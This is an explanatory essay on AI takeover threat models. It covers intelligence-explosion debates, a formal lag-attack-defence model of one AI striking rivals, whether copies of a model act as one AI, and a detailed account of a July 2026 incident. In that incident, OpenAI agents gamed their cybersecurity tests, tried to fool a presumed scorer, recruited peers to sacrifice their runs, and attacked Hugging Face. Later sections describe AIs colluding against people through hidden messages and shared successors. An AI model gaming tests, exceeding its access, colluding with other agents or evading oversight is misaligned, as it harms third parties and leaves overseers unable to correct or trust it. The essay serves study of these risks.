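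Even when AI does much of the research, the pace may rise less than expected, because the remaining tasks, such as waiting for an experiment or deciding what to try next, limit it. If AI completed half of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Automating a quarter of the work in the same way would speed research up by a third. A report that AI performs a large share of a company's research is good evidence of self-improvement, but it isn't evidence of an explosion unless the company's overall pace has risen too.

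### Would one project pull away?

In an exchange that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its own tools to make better tools, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

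Hanson expects AI developers to behave much like tool companies, which already use tools to make better tools, though none has taken over the world. These companies specialise, buy what they lack from others and sell what they make, so each company's progress helps the others.

Hanson doesn't deny that change could be fast, but he finds a *local* explosion very unlikely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of one, in which a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture, and apply it to their own system. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* uses "foom" for the same idea, a rapid explosion that begins with one small system. Hanson regards intelligence as an average over many mental tasks. If that is right, getting better at nearly everything usually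 takes many separate improvements, and a small team is unlikely to make them all before anyone else does.

Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that knowledge spreads to rivals. Knowledge crosses borders, which helps other countries keep up with the most advanced one even though its knowledge helps it to produce more. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. By contrast, early humans left chimpanzees behind because useful human genes could not spread to them. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether one AI's advances would spread to its rivals as knowledge spreads between countries, or fail to spread, as human genes did.

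One project is more likely to pull far ahead of the others, as humans did of chimpanzees, if projects are few and secretive and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. Projects are more likely to stay close together, as countries do, if there are many of them, their systems are similar, and they often trade improvements. Yudkowsky thought one project would probably pull ahead, mainly because he expected self-improvement to bring such large gains that little else would matter. In an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it.

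He also conceded part of Hanson's argument. Chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code openly, and this made him take the possibility of a world with many competing AIs more seriously.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* addresses the same issue in terms of *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A fast takeoff could end before a second project began its own, while a slow one would leave time for many projects to catch up, or to copy or steal the leader's work.

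How far the leader pulls ahead in capability depends on how long its head start is relative to its doubling time. Suppose, to simplify, that two AIs double in capability at the same constant rate and that one is three months ahead. If doubling takes three months, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. If doubling takes a week, the same three months contain thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. If progress slows as the systems improve, this ratio shrinks.

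Early writers often imagined doubling times of hours or even seconds because they assumed a machine mind would think as fast as a processor performs its basic operations. Large language models are much slower because each word they produce takes an enormous number of operations. Training takes even longer. At the start of 2026, a new large model commonly took three to six months to train, so a developer six months ahead could complete only one or two rounds of improvement before a rival reached its starting point. Getting more chips and electricity also takes months or years, no matter how capable the AI is.

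Some improvements avoid this delay. Without changing a model's weights, developers can rewrite the software that gives it tools and divides up its tasks. A future AI might also learn continuously while it works, as people do. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go without another round of training, which is probably the best remaining reason to take a very fast intelligence explosion seriously.

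Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their debate long after 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and further exchanges up to 2017. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change in 2018, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. The case against a single winner therefore does not depend on Hanson's failed forecast about brain copies.

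### From a lead to power, and from power to suppression

A more capable AI still has to affect something outside its own computers. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and uses the results to build tiny factories. Some of those laboratories promised delivery within seventy-two hours. But designing a molecule is very different from building a working factory from it, which could take many failed attempts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

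An AI whose only goal was to stop rival projects could try something simpler than winning elections or cornering markets, which would take years when the next competitor might be only months behind. It might break into rivals' computers and delete the weights, or insert small, hard-to-trace errors into the training code that made their models worse.

Whether sabotage would work depends on the balance between cyber attack and defence, and capable AI helps both. A laboratory a few months behind would have an AI nearly as capable as the leader's checking its software. The leader would also have to find every copy of the rival's weights, including any stored offline.

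Even if the leader could shut out its rivals, it might not choose to. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, which is about rival nations as well as AIs, calls it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench themselves. That depends on their motives. The claim seems fairly safe for an AI that wants one particular future and expects its rivals to want another. It seems less safe for an AI with modest goals, or for a company whose staff can refuse to go along, as can the courts and the government.

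### The lag-attack-defence model

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein turned the last steps of the argument into a model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with two AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically, and ask whether the leader can attack before the second has defended itself. They measure everything in time:

- *takeoff time* (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence;
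- *lag time* (LT) is how long after the leader's takeoff begins the second AI's takeoff begins;
- *attack time* (AT) is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack;
- *defence time* (DT) is how long the second AI needs to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT. The defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

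TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

and since takeoff time is on both sides, this reduces to

AT < LT + DT.

The outcome is unipolar when attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. If an attack takes ten days, and the second AI starts eight days late and needs five to defend itself, the leader wins with three days to spare, even though defending takes half as long as attacking.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the result is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. Bostrom had argued that how takeoff unfolds matters. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the *crossover*, the point at which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month head start, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. For Bostrom, this gap in ability gives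 the leader its decisive advantage. In the model, the gap makes no difference because an attack always disables an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter if greater ability improved an attack's odds of success.

Takeoff time can also matter indirectly. An AI that becomes superintelligent before it starts acting on its own would probably need less time to attack or defend. Takeoff time also changes the leader's head start unless both systems take equally long. A follower that learned from the leader's published work might take off faster and catch up.

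Nobody knows the three remaining times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve around an average. The table shows their two examples and adds the steps between their inputs and answers, with standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) in brackets.

| | Long lag, quick attack | Short lag, slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | 60 (SD 3) | 15 (SD 3) |
| Attack time | 6 (SD 1) | 30 (SD 3) |
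| Defence time | 3 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) |
| Average margin, LT + DT − AT | 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 | 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 |
| SD of the margin | √(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.3 | √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4 |
| Chance that the margin is above zero | nearly 1 | about 0.003 |

When the three times vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add. With the long lag, the average margin is about seventeen standard deviations above zero, so the leader practically always wins. With the short lag, it is about 2.75 standard deviations below zero, so the leader wins only 0.3 per cent of the time if the margin follows a bell curve.

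Both results look so certain because the assumed ranges are so narrow, and neither is a forecast. If the standard deviations of lag and attack time in the second example rise from 3 to 15 while the averages stay the same, the leader's chance rises from 0.003 to about 0.29. Anyone unsure whether a lag will last weeks or months should get a much less decisive answer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a rougher method that requires only ranking the lag, the attack and the defence by length. The leader must win if either the defence or the lag alone takes longer than the attack. For someone who expects a lag of months and an attack or defence of days, they suggest probabilities that add up to at least 0.92 for a unipolar outcome.

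They lean towards thinking the leader would have the advantage, partly because of cybersecurity research. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. They will probably find different flaws, so the attacker gets in. But as both sides invest more, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws, which can shift the advantage to defence. So this evidence depends on how thoroughly the second AI can search its own systems.

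### What the model assumes

The simplest version makes the leader attack automatically. A more realistic leader would compare its prospects. Let *p* be its estimated chance of success, and let *V*, *F* and *N* be the values it places on victory, on a failed attack and on not attacking. It attacks if

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*.

If an AI values victory over a rival at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 50, because the rival could do little in return, the chance need only be above 20 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that an AI would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

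The leader must also know that it is ahead. An AI in second place can attack successfully only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the other side's defence time, which is much harder. An AI that attacks while behind may also leave itself undefended and be destroyed. Uncertainty about who is ahead therefore makes defence more attractive to everyone.

Each additional rival makes attacking less attractive, because an AI that wants to end up alone must beat them all and divide its resources between the attacks. Even with a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of beating them all if the contests were independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively think people would be safer with several AIs than with one, discuss ways to make AIs less sure of winning and to make a failed attack worse for the attacker.

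Their model leaves out bargaining. They argue that the weaker AI has little reason to make concessions, because the stronger one could accept them and attack anyway. The fictional computers Colossus and Guardian merged instead of fighting. Real systems might find ways to make promises they could not break, and the model would then predict the wrong number of remaining independent powers.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model also leaves out people. They think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, with no natural equivalent of lag time. An AI that defeats the other AIs in this model may still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, so it may not yet have taken over.

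### Why a short public lead doesn't settle the matter

Competition among AI developers lets outsiders roughly estimate how long rivals take to catch up with a leader. If several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another, an advantage seems hard to keep. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect shorter lags when more projects are competing, but they add that an unpredictable jump in ability could leave a long gap before anyone else matched it.

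A comparison of released models measures only the gap between products. A developer can use a model internally long before selling it, or never sell it. The model's most valuable use might be research on its successor, and outsiders would not see that research.

Suppose two companies progress at the same speed, with one three months ahead. The leader then builds a model that doubles its pace of research, and keeps the model private. Over the next six months, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate while its rival makes six months' worth, so the lead grows from three months to nine. Anyone who looked only at public models would still see a three-month lead, or might even see the rival in front.

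The hidden lead could also be smaller than this. The rival may have a private model too, hire people who know how the leader did it, or steal the weights. The leader's research might slow again once it ran short of computing power. Public rankings are good evidence that nobody has yet turned a released model into an unbeatable lead, but weak evidence about what a company could do with a model it kept private. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, including how long they use models before release, how much computing power they give to AI research, and above all whether that research is speeding up overall.

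### Does the winner have to strike suddenly?

In most of the old stories, the machine becomes powerful and seizes control in a single event. In the argument for a single winner, gaining abilities and seizing control are separate processes, and either can be fast while the other is slow.

In Hanson's picture, the world economy might double every month without any AI seizing control, because the growth is spread over many systems. People could still be left behind and lose influence in such an economy because, as Yudkowsky points out, human brains cannot download the improvements that AI systems would trade with one another.

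AI could also improve slowly over decades and still end up able to carry out an attack in days. Only the attack itself has to be short for the seizure to look sudden, and the preparations could take years if nobody noticed them.

A third possibility is that a larger AI pulls ahead without attacking, by earning a higher rate of return on its resources than smaller ones do. Its share of the world's resources would then keep growing. An AI whose resources grew 12 per cent a year while a rival's grew 10 per cent would double its size relative to that rival in about thirty-nine years. Its rivals would have decades to notice and join forces against it, so this route to a single winner is easy to interrupt. If growth rates were a hundred times higher, though, rivals might have only months.

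Colossus takes over in days without an intelligence explosion because it already controls the American nuclear arsenal. A modern AI would need a much smaller lead to seize control suddenly if people had already put it in charge of weapons, computer networks or its competitors' laboratories.

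## When many copies of one model count as one AI

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start their model with two AI systems, a leader and a follower, and assume that such systems can be counted. Counting was easy when each AI was one huge machine. A company that runs 100,000 instances of one model could say that it has one AI or 100,000, and the difference matters for judging how strong a takeover attempt would be. The instances are about as dangerous as one enormous machine if they would act together against people, but they are more like many separate AIs if each keeps to its own task.

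People who call a group of AIs "one AI" may mean any of four things:

- *Same hardware*: they run on one computer, or at least in one building.
- *Same weights*: they are copies of one trained model.
- *Same goals*: they are trying to bring about the same result.
- *Joint action*: they coordinate, each doing part of a larger job.

Colossus meets all four criteria while it works alone, because there is only one of it. Once it joins Guardian, the two have common goals and act jointly, but their hardware is in two countries and neither is a copy of the other. Of the four, only joint action can overthrow anyone, and the other three matter because they make it more or less likely.

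### How the four come apart

Suppose a couple selling a flat and a possible buyer both ask the same AI service to negotiate for them. The service starts two instances with identical weights, and it may process both on the same chip at the same time, since servers usually handle many users' requests together. Yet one instance is trying to raise the price and the other to lower it. Counting chips can also give too high a number of AIs, because a single instance of a large model usually needs several chips.

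Two companies might each tell their own model to eliminate malaria. The models would have different weights and run on different continents, but they would have the same goal. If neither had information about the other, they might still interfere with each other, for example by competing for the same scarce drug.

Joint action doesn't require a shared goal either. Once the two negotiators have agreed on a price, they can work together on the paperwork, although each would have preferred a different one.

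The hardest case is a group of instances that each want a high reward for themselves. Their goals differ, even though "I want a high reward" describes them all, because "I" refers to a different instance each time. Bostrom's convergence case raised the same difficulty with two people who both want to own the same house.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

A goal about the world, such as ending malaria, unites copies because the same event satisfies all of them, whichever copy brings it about. A goal about oneself divides them because one copy can succeed while the others fail.

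The difference is clearest when an instance must give something up to help the group. Suppose an instance has a 10 per cent chance of passing its own test, and could give up that chance to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 200 other instances by one percentage point each. On average, running the experiment would lose 0.1 passes and gain two. An instance that wants as many passes as possible, no matter whose, should run it, while one that wants only its own pass should refuse. But if an instance's own chance has already fallen to zero, it loses nothing by helping, so even a slight concern for the others is enough reason to run the experiment.

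Selfish copies can also trade favours, as selfish people do, but they have a reason to cooperate that strangers don't. Two copies in the same position, with the same information, will probably make the same decision. An instance might therefore reason that if it refuses to help, the others will too, and that it would do better if everyone helped. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because an instance's decision doesn't cause its copies to decide the same way. The argument is weaker when the copies differ in what they know or stand to lose.

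An instance may have goals at more than one level. The negotiators take instructions from opposed clients, but training may have given every copy a further aim that neither client asked for. If that aim is for the model's weights to stay in use, the two instances have a reason to cooperate even while they argue about the flat. If each instance instead wants to keep itself running, they may compete for the same chips. Relying on opposed instructions to stop copies from cooperating assumes that the instructions outweigh whatever the copies have in common.

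### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Arguments that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage usually involve a single AI far more intelligent than people. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that enough AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous too. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and estimates how many of them there would be.

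The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. A developer that spent the same amount of computing on running copies would get

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the United States' armed forces including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

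Both inputs come from researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing human-level AI might need. Karnofsky chose values for an AI that arrives around 2036, and notes that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the two inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing to run and everything else stayed the same, there would be 30 million copies.

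Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, based its estimate on the hardware that OpenAI already had. It estimated that GPT-5 was producing 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, and they still lacked many human skills.

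The number of copies also depends on how a company divides its computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading developer will be able to use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at fifty times human speed. Together, they would have as much thinking time as about 50 million people.

A group's output grows more slowly than its size because its members duplicate work and wait for one another. Economists describe this with a number called λ (lambda), which is 1 when a job divides perfectly and lower when workers get in each other's way. In the usual formula, *n* workers finish a job *n*^λ times as fast as one. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes an estimate by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten times as many agents would then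 finish a job only three to five times as fast. Ord found that human teams lose about as much efficiency, so this hardly affects Karnofsky's comparison, which only requires the AIs to cooperate about as well as the people opposing them.

The weakest part of the argument is its starting assumption, because Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside whether AIs would want to overthrow anyone and whether they would cooperate. According to a reply under a cross-posted copy of the Cold Takes essay, there is no clear answer, but shared goals are reasonably likely if developers use highly similar processes to make the AIs. Copying a file is the most similar process possible. But the two negotiators show that identical weights don't guarantee shared goals, so Karnofsky's 300 million copies could act together against humans or just be a very large workforce.

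### What copying does to the off switch

People in the old stories want to reach the machine and turn it off. Karnofsky agrees that this tactic would also hinder a population of AIs. Most of them would run in a limited number of large data centres, which people could attack or disconnect if everyone could see that the AIs had turned hostile. This concentration of hardware would give the AIs some of the single machine's vulnerability, even though no one data centre would be essential.

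Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to avoid that situation by behaving well until they have what he calls a headquarters, meaning servers and property that nobody would shut down. People might rent the servers for them because they were greedy, afraid or deceived, and the authorities would see only an ordinary business. Keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger, because one escaped copy could become many wherever it found hardware. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AIs but plenty of computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

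Switching off is really several remedies, depending on what makes the AIs one.

| What unites the AIs | What would break them up | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same hardware | Cutting the power | Copies running or stored elsewhere |
| Same weights | Deleting every copy of the file | Other models with similar training |
| Same goals | Retraining the model | Unaltered copies in other hands |
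| Joint action | Cutting communication | Instances that may find one another again |

Shared weights help the defenders in one respect. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in one instance has found it in all of them and can correct every future copy by retraining the model once. Nobody could do this with Colossus, because there was no second copy to examine in a laboratory.

But an instance with goals about the world needn't resist its own shutdown if enough other copies keep running. So engineers who stop one copy without trouble learn little about what would happen if they tried to stop them all.

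### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI model instances acted together against the company's wishes. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. But many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in, and agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board and asked for ideas.

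*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

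Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the records of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

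What an agent "believed" or "wanted" here is an inference from the reasoning it wrote out as it worked, which the investigators could read.

### Leaders, volunteers and refusals

Some agents began to direct others, though nobody had appointed them as leaders. The founder of the board, PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], complained of duplicated effort and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of thirty agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes".

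The group also invented rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had altered shared work despite its request to hold off, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague.

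Some experiments were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left and urged them to volunteer for the sake of what the agents called the "collective". One volunteer was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in when a colleague argued that its score was already lost while the result could save hundreds. A third hesitated because it had a large budget left, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

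These exchanges look more like bargaining between individuals than a single agent acting. Agents that cared only about the group's total would not have needed promises or pressure, and would not have weighed their own losses. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run an ambitious version, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. The agents were not purely selfish, though, since many shared discoveries that could not help them.

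The agents' motives for joining the attack were similarly mixed. The investigators had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, often after noting that it was outside their task. A few held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would be manipulation, and the other agent obeyed. The investigators found three to six agents that considered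 warning a human, but none that tried.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which they judged to cover just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity between 7 and 13 July. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions.

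The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whatever transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking group was, and they could not rule out that the analysing agents deliberately deceived them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any description of how unified the group was.

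They had agreed not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* notes that their remit also excluded a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### How far the agents were one AI

The agents counted as many under the hardware test, since each worked in its own computing environment. They were nearly one under the test of weights, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model. The other 5 per cent or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the joint action involved two models from the same company. The test of goals gave a mixed result, because the agents had separate tasks and scores but all thought they had to fool the same scorer.

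The agents clearly counted as one AI in the sense that they acted together, but only a small part of the copies did so. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. Identical weights made the agents ready to cooperate, but this had little effect until they found a way to communicate.

That readiness persisted after an attempt to separate them. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. On 6 July, after their traffic caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the shared software they were using, which erased the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July with the model's weights unchanged, and on 8 July new instances were writing to one another again.

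Switching off the agents worked, at least for a time. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. But the board that the first group had built was still there. A later group found it and adopted the first group's method of signing messages, although no instance had survived to teach it.

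### One mind, or the wrong training and a bad test?

David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation campaigns for a halt to AI development, compares an AI swarm to a colony of bees. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says that bees all work for the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Like a bee colony, the group in July divided up work without an overall commander, kept knowledge that no member had, and continued after individual members were gone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

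The comparison fits the agents' motives less well. Most worker bees leave no offspring, so their genes do best when the colony does. Each agent in July had its own test to pass, and in many of the messages one agent tried to persuade another to stop caring about passing its own.

Others attribute the incident to decisions made by the people who set it up. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The judge who wasn't even there") gives exact figures of 1,206 agents and 688 attackers, and blames faulty tasks, training that taught the models never to give up, and a shared delusion about the scorer. ExploitGym itself estimates that between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks may have been impossible. An agent that will try almost anything will eventually try something illegitimate if it has no legitimate way to succeed.

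OpenAI's statements support much of this. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts most of the responsibility on the internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to the company's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained that model to "advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company found evidence its training may have inadvertently contributed to the incident.

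OpenAI had worked hard to achieve this collaboration. In interviews summarised by Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to pursue objectives together. He called this very difficult because earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from others disrupted their reasoning. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that such training might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. If agents that seek help are more likely to earn a reward, training strengthens the habit in the weights, and every later copy starts with it.

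Groupthink made matters worse. In a New York Times column reprinted by The Indian Express, Kevin Roose described a "mob mentality" among agents that were effectively copies of one another, though none seemed especially reckless by itself. Copies are poor at checking each other's work. If three independent reviewers each miss an error 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it 10 per cent of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

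The agents did correct some mistakes. When one announced a theory about why their computing environments sometimes reset, others reported counterexamples, and the theory lost support. Shared weights may have led the agents to misread the description of the scorer in the same way, but their belief about it lasted longer because they had no easy way to test it. An agent could learn how the scorer worked only after submitting its answer, when its run was over.

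Krueger's description and the explanation from training could both be right, since one concerns how the group behaved and the other why. They differ more in what they imply for the future. If the swarm had a will of its own, it would turn to something else even if the tests were improved. If the causes were impossible tasks and a habit of never giving up, fixing them should remove most of the behaviour. The July evidence favours the second view, because nearly all the agents' projects were aimed at passing the test, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when the attack revealed nothing useful. But impossible tasks also occur outside tests, and a company that sells persistent, collaborative agents can't promise that its customers will never set one.

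### Would a mixed group have done the same?

The events of July don't show whether the agents cooperated because they were copies. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, and nobody has published how many instances of each model found the board and turned away. An experiment could separate the possible causes by giving the same task to teams of copies and to mixed teams, and telling only some agents who their partners were. If copies cooperated more than mixed teams only when they knew they were copies, recognition would be the cause. Similar habits would be a better explanation if copies cooperated more even without knowing.

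Experiments on team size test whether a group of copies can do more than one copy with more time. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, but Brown gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit. However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams outscored single agents on some tests even when the single agents had ample time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks.

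Speed alone could be enough for a takeover. If one instance would need three years to carry out a plan, people would have three years to notice it, but a thousand instances might finish before anyone had agreed on what was happening. The copies would only need to act together until people could no longer take back control. They would have no reason to stop cooperating then if they shared a goal about the world. If each wanted something for itself, they might start to fight over what they had won, but people would not necessarily get any of it back.

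## Whether rival AIs would join forces or check one another

AIs with different makers and goals have less reason to act together than copies of one model do, and some people hope that such AIs would protect humanity by keeping one another in check. If several AIs existed, none was much stronger than the rest, and most or all were misaligned, they might ally against people, fight one another, or restrain one another so that none could take over. They might also do these things in turn, since allies can turn on each other once they have won.

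Restraint among AIs helps people only if it also limits how the AIs treat people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to the Foresight Institute's optimistic book *Gaming the Future*, argues that AIs might deal with one another through voluntary agreements, with checks and balances like those in the US constitution, and still act towards humanity as an unchecked government.

Allied AIs could also merge by handing their power to one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Under Raemon and Dakara's definition, a merged agent that took over the world would end the multipolar scenario. Other people call a world multipolar only while serious conflict between its AIs is possible, so they would call it unipolar once the AIs cooperate reliably, even without a merger. The United States is similarly hard to classify, because it contains over 330 million people with different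 values but usually counts as one actor in world politics. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the future will be multipolar while expecting the same events.

### The case for an alliance

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the twenty would obviously cooperate with one another and leave people out.

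Rival AIs could join forces without liking each other or wanting similar things. Suppose two AIs each value the whole world at 100. If they remove people and divide the world, each gets 50, but if people stay in charge and can switch them off, each expects only 5. Both therefore gain by working together against people, even if each wants a larger share. They would have no basis for a deal if one's gain were always exactly the other's loss. A developer might try to arrange this by giving two AIs opposite goals, but anyone who could set goals that precisely could probably build an aligned AI instead.

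In Yudkowsky's example of a deal between AIs, one AI designs molecular machinery and another checks the designs on people's behalf. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, if the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. In a simpler version, the designer's design contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, and the checker can see this but people can't.

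Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* that AIs with conflicting goals could join forces. Very good reasoners may come to reason alike, so each could predict the others by examining its own thinking, as copies of one model might. If the AIs can communicate at all, they might also hide messages in unusual phrasing or odd programming habits that only a superintelligence would notice. After getting rid of people, they could build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own and give it all their resources.

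For two AIs, such a successor would try to maximise

*w*₁ × *U*₁ + *w*₂ × *U*₂

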